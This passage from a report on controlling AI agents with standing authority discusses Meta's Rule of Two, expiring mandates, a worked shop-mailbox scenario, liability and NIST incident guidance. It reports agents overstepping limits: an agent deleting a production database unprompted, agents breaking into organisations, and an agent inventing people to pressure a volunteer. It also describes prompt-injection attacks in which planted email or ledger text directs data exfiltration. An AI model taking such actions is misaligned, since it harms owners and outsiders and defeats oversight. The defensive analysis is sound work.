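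Logs should likewise come from the software that carries out the actions, because an attacker who can influence an agent's actions can also influence its account of them. Rollback is harder, and Ding and colleagues call it the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. Restoring a customer record doesn't correct the emails the agent wrote while the record was wrong, and the owner may not know which emails those were.

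A remote stop has to end the task and revoke the agent's credentials, which OpenAI treats separately. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Summer Yue could do neither from her phone, where she had only a chat window. A better remote stop would have helped her, but only because she was watching.

### Meta's Rule of Two

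Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which powers an agent can combine. It is a response to prompt injection, which Meta considers unsolved. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change things or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context window, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

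Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message. The message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to an attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties. The designer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by keeping it in a test environment without real data. To remove C, the designer can let it send mail only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

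Each version blocks the attack, but none could run a public mailbox unattended, because that job involves reading mail from strangers, looking up their records and writing back. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit the rule easily, including background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Much of the work owners want from a standing agent is of this kind.

The rule also addresses only harm from hostile text, and Meta warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive permissions. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can access and change live systems, which satisfies the rule as long as it reads only trusted material. The PocketOS agent had similar powers, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that hostile text misled it, so it could have followed the rule and still deleted the database.

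Memory files create another gap because the rule applies to a single session. An agent can read a hostile web page in one session, save a note about it, and open the note the next day with access to private data. Each session has only two of the properties, but the attacker's text still reaches an agent that has the third. To close this gap, the software would have to treat notes from untrusted sources as untrusted in every later session.

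### Mandates that expire

Owners can also divide standing authority into separate grants, one for each run of a job. In Silverlock's model, someone approves a template for a recurring job, and for each run, software issues a new credential that expires when the run ends.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. Each run lasts at most ten minutes. The agent may read those three sources, use a support service for certain exceptions, and post a summary to one internal channel. When the agent fetches the report, the software cuts off its access to the processor and the support service before showing it the contents. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet, because permissions can only shrink during a run. One ledger contains planted text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case, and the software blocks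 the agent when it tries to do so.

This is a design with a worked example, not a test, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network services the design relies on. The example also favours the design, because the nightly summary contains only a status and some totals in a fixed format, with no free text that could leak information. A mailbox agent, by contrast, has to write sentences to strangers.

Others recommend parts of the same approach. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to standing expansions of authority. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* describes a system in which access requires approval and can expire, and each agent has a human sponsor. The system notifies other responsible people when the sponsor is about to change, so an agent shouldn't continue unsupervised after its sponsor leaves the company.

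In *Agents Don't Need Your Passport, They Need Your Authority*, McGuinness compares ordinary access to a passport, which gets someone across a border, and continuing authority to a power of attorney, which lets them act once they are there. He argues that companies have mature systems for granting access but no widely adopted way to grant continuing authority for a stated purpose and let the owner revoke it independently.

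Shorter mandates limit how long an agent's errors can last, though they don't make it less likely to mishandle any given email. If a false note enters the agent's memory at a random moment and nobody notices it, it stays there on average for half the mandate, which is three and a half days if the mandate lasts a week and six months if it lasts a year. This assumes that the agent starts each mandate without its old notes. Someone has to decide which notes to carry over, because an agent that keeps them all also keeps the error, and an agent that keeps none loses the record that a customer is waiting for a replacement.

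Renewal can also become a formality. An owner who clicks "renew" every Monday without reading anything has granted standing authority in 52 instalments.

### A shared mailbox for a year

Suppose a furniture shop gives an agent access to its customer mailbox, which three employees also use. About 40 emails arrive each day, or 14,600 a year. The agent answers questions, arranges deliveries and is allowed to refund up to $50. If it made one serious mistake per 1,000 emails, it would make about 15 a year.

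In the simplest set-up, the agent has the mailbox password, a file of written rules and a permanent memory. A year gives this arrangement many chances to go wrong:

- In February, a customer writes that an employee promised her free delivery on every order. The agent saves this as a fact and later applies it to other customers.
- In May, an email that appears to come from a supplier gives new bank details, and the agent updates the records.
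- In July, the employee who set up the agent leaves. Nobody else knows what its rules are.
- In October, the agent clears out old mail to save space and deletes correspondence about a disputed order.

The shop could instead treat each email thread as a separate task. The software starts a new session with the thread, that customer's order record, and a fresh copy of the rules, which only the owner can edit. The agent can reply only to the address on the order, and it cannot delete mail or change bank details. The payment system blocks refunds above $50 each or $300 a week in total. An employee approves any reply that promises goods or makes an exception. The arrangement lapses at the end of each month unless a named employee renews it after reading a list of refunds, complaints and blocked actions.

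This prevents the October deletion and the May change of bank details. The false promise in February can still affect one customer but no longer becomes a general rule, and the July departure is discovered by the next renewal. If the agent gives refunds to anyone who asks, the shop loses about $1,300 before the monthly review. Without a review, the weekly cap would allow a loss of $15,600 over the year.

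The agent still has all three properties in Meta's rule, so Meta would want a person to approve its replies. The shop relies on a weaker protection. Someone who hijacks the agent through their own thread can obtain only their own order details, which the agent can send only to the address the shop already has.

At two minutes each, checking every reply would take employees about 487 hours a year, and the shop would gain little from the agent. If only one reply in ten needed approval, checking would take about 49 hours. Employees could also read a random tenth of the remaining replies. They would probably miss a single bad reply, but if a faulty rule spoiled one reply a day, they would find one of them after about ten days on average.

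The software can still misjudge whether a reply contains a promise. For example, "don't worry, we'll sort out the scratched table" may or may not be one. An agent cautious enough not to promise too much may also leave customers waiting for an answer.

When employees share the mailbox, the agent can also leak information from one to another. Silverlock describes an agent that serves both Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. The agent leaks the figures if it answers Bob from a summary it made for Alice, but it is less useful to Alice if it uses only what both may see. He says he is "not comfortable" claiming that anyone can build a complete solution today. He cites a test called CI-Work, in which agents in simulated company workflows violated privacy in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases. The furniture shop can avoid most of this risk by keeping staff disputes and payroll out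 of the mailbox, but a personnel department could not.

In the divided set-up, the agent gets thousands of short mandates but never holds standing authority over the mailbox. The software and the employee who renews the arrangement keep the lasting control. The shop can therefore have an agent answering its mail all year even if the claim about agents is correct.

This works because most customer threads are separate, but managing people is harder to divide into short tasks. Luna was slow to notice that one employee kept arriving late, and starting a new session for every shift would make such a pattern even harder to see. An owner gains less from dividing a job this way the more it depends on judging how things have developed over months.

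### Who answers for harm

If the shop's agent promises a customer a free table, she will complain to the shop. OpenAI likewise writes in its guide that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome." This is a sensible starting point, because the owner chose the job, the permissions and the amount of supervision. It also suits OpenAI, which supplies models and might otherwise face claims.

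The requester may share the blame. Natalie Shapira asked Ash to reset its email and approved the step twice, although she was a researcher testing the agent. A fraudster who sends false bank details is more clearly at fault than the shop, but the shop may never find him. But a customer who asks for a discount and gets one has done nothing wrong.

The maker of the framework (the software that connects the model to tools and accounts) decides what an agent can do by default. If an agent harms an outsider, OpenClaw's developers can cite their warnings about letting strangers message it, but the outsider can respond that the defaults let it run commands without approval. OpenAI accepts that the company operating a platform takes on more responsibility when it also runs the agent and stores its credentials, but OpenAI still leaves the customer responsible for deciding what access to grant.

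The model provider trained the behaviour, and only the provider can change it in the model itself. Its responsibility seems greatest when a model does something harmful that no reasonable owner would have thought to forbid, such as inventing people to pressure a volunteer, and smaller when the owner turned off safeguards or gave the agent far more access than it needed.

Shapira and colleagues leave open how responsibility should be divided and call on legal scholars and policymakers to work on the question. They mean the responsibility of people and institutions, not of the agent. Any division also depends on evidence, and NIST warns that shared credentials make it hard to prove who carried out a transaction. An owner who lends an agent a personal password may therefore be unable to show afterwards which of them acted.

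In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) defined an "SI control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) The AI system is the source of the harm in an SI control incident, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary security incident.

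The deletion at PocketOS appears to fit the definition, because nobody had told the agent to delete anything. An email assistant that forwards private messages after a prompt injection does not fit, because the agencies count an attacker's instruction as an instruction. The distinction helps investigators because the two cases need different repairs, though it matters less to the person whose messages leaked.

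The definition partly addresses a complaint Anthropic made in March. NIST's existing frameworks dealt with outside attackers and deliberate misuse, and had no category for an agent that causes harm while using permissions its owner gave it. The new term covers such an agent if it violates limits the owner only implied. How the term applies to misunderstandings is less clear. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes everything that fits either one, which is arguably what the words mean.

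The definition comes with ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They include giving agents as little access as possible, building ways to stop them quickly, and expecting them to find any gap in the controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that developers should confirm they have contained the problem before agents resume work. The practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate agents, though others that deploy agents can use them too.

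Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that this guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes works for a security company that stands to gain from this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic first contacted about its agents' break-ins had noticed them, and an organisation that doesn't know an agent has harmed it cannot hold anyone responsible.

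### NIST's work on agent standards

The incident practices are part of a wider US effort to agree on how companies should control agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and how agents prove their identity. It aims to promote the use of agents as well as make them safer.

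NIST began by asking for comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Respondents also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. A separate paper on agents' identity and authorisation drew more than 600 responses.

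More specific guidance followed in the autumn. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles for managing agents' identities, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are high. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

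These principles favour short mandates and enforced limits over trust in the agent's judgement. They are not yet a finished standard that an owner can use when buying or certifying an agent. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and a practice guide with tested example systems is still to come.

Companies are closer than individuals to meeting the conditions for giving agents standing authority, because they can issue an agent its own account and decide what each service will accept from it. When someone gives an agent a personal password, banks and shops struggle to tell the agent from its owner. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at ways to issue agents their own credentials tied to a user's identity, but in August NIST described that work as in its early phases.
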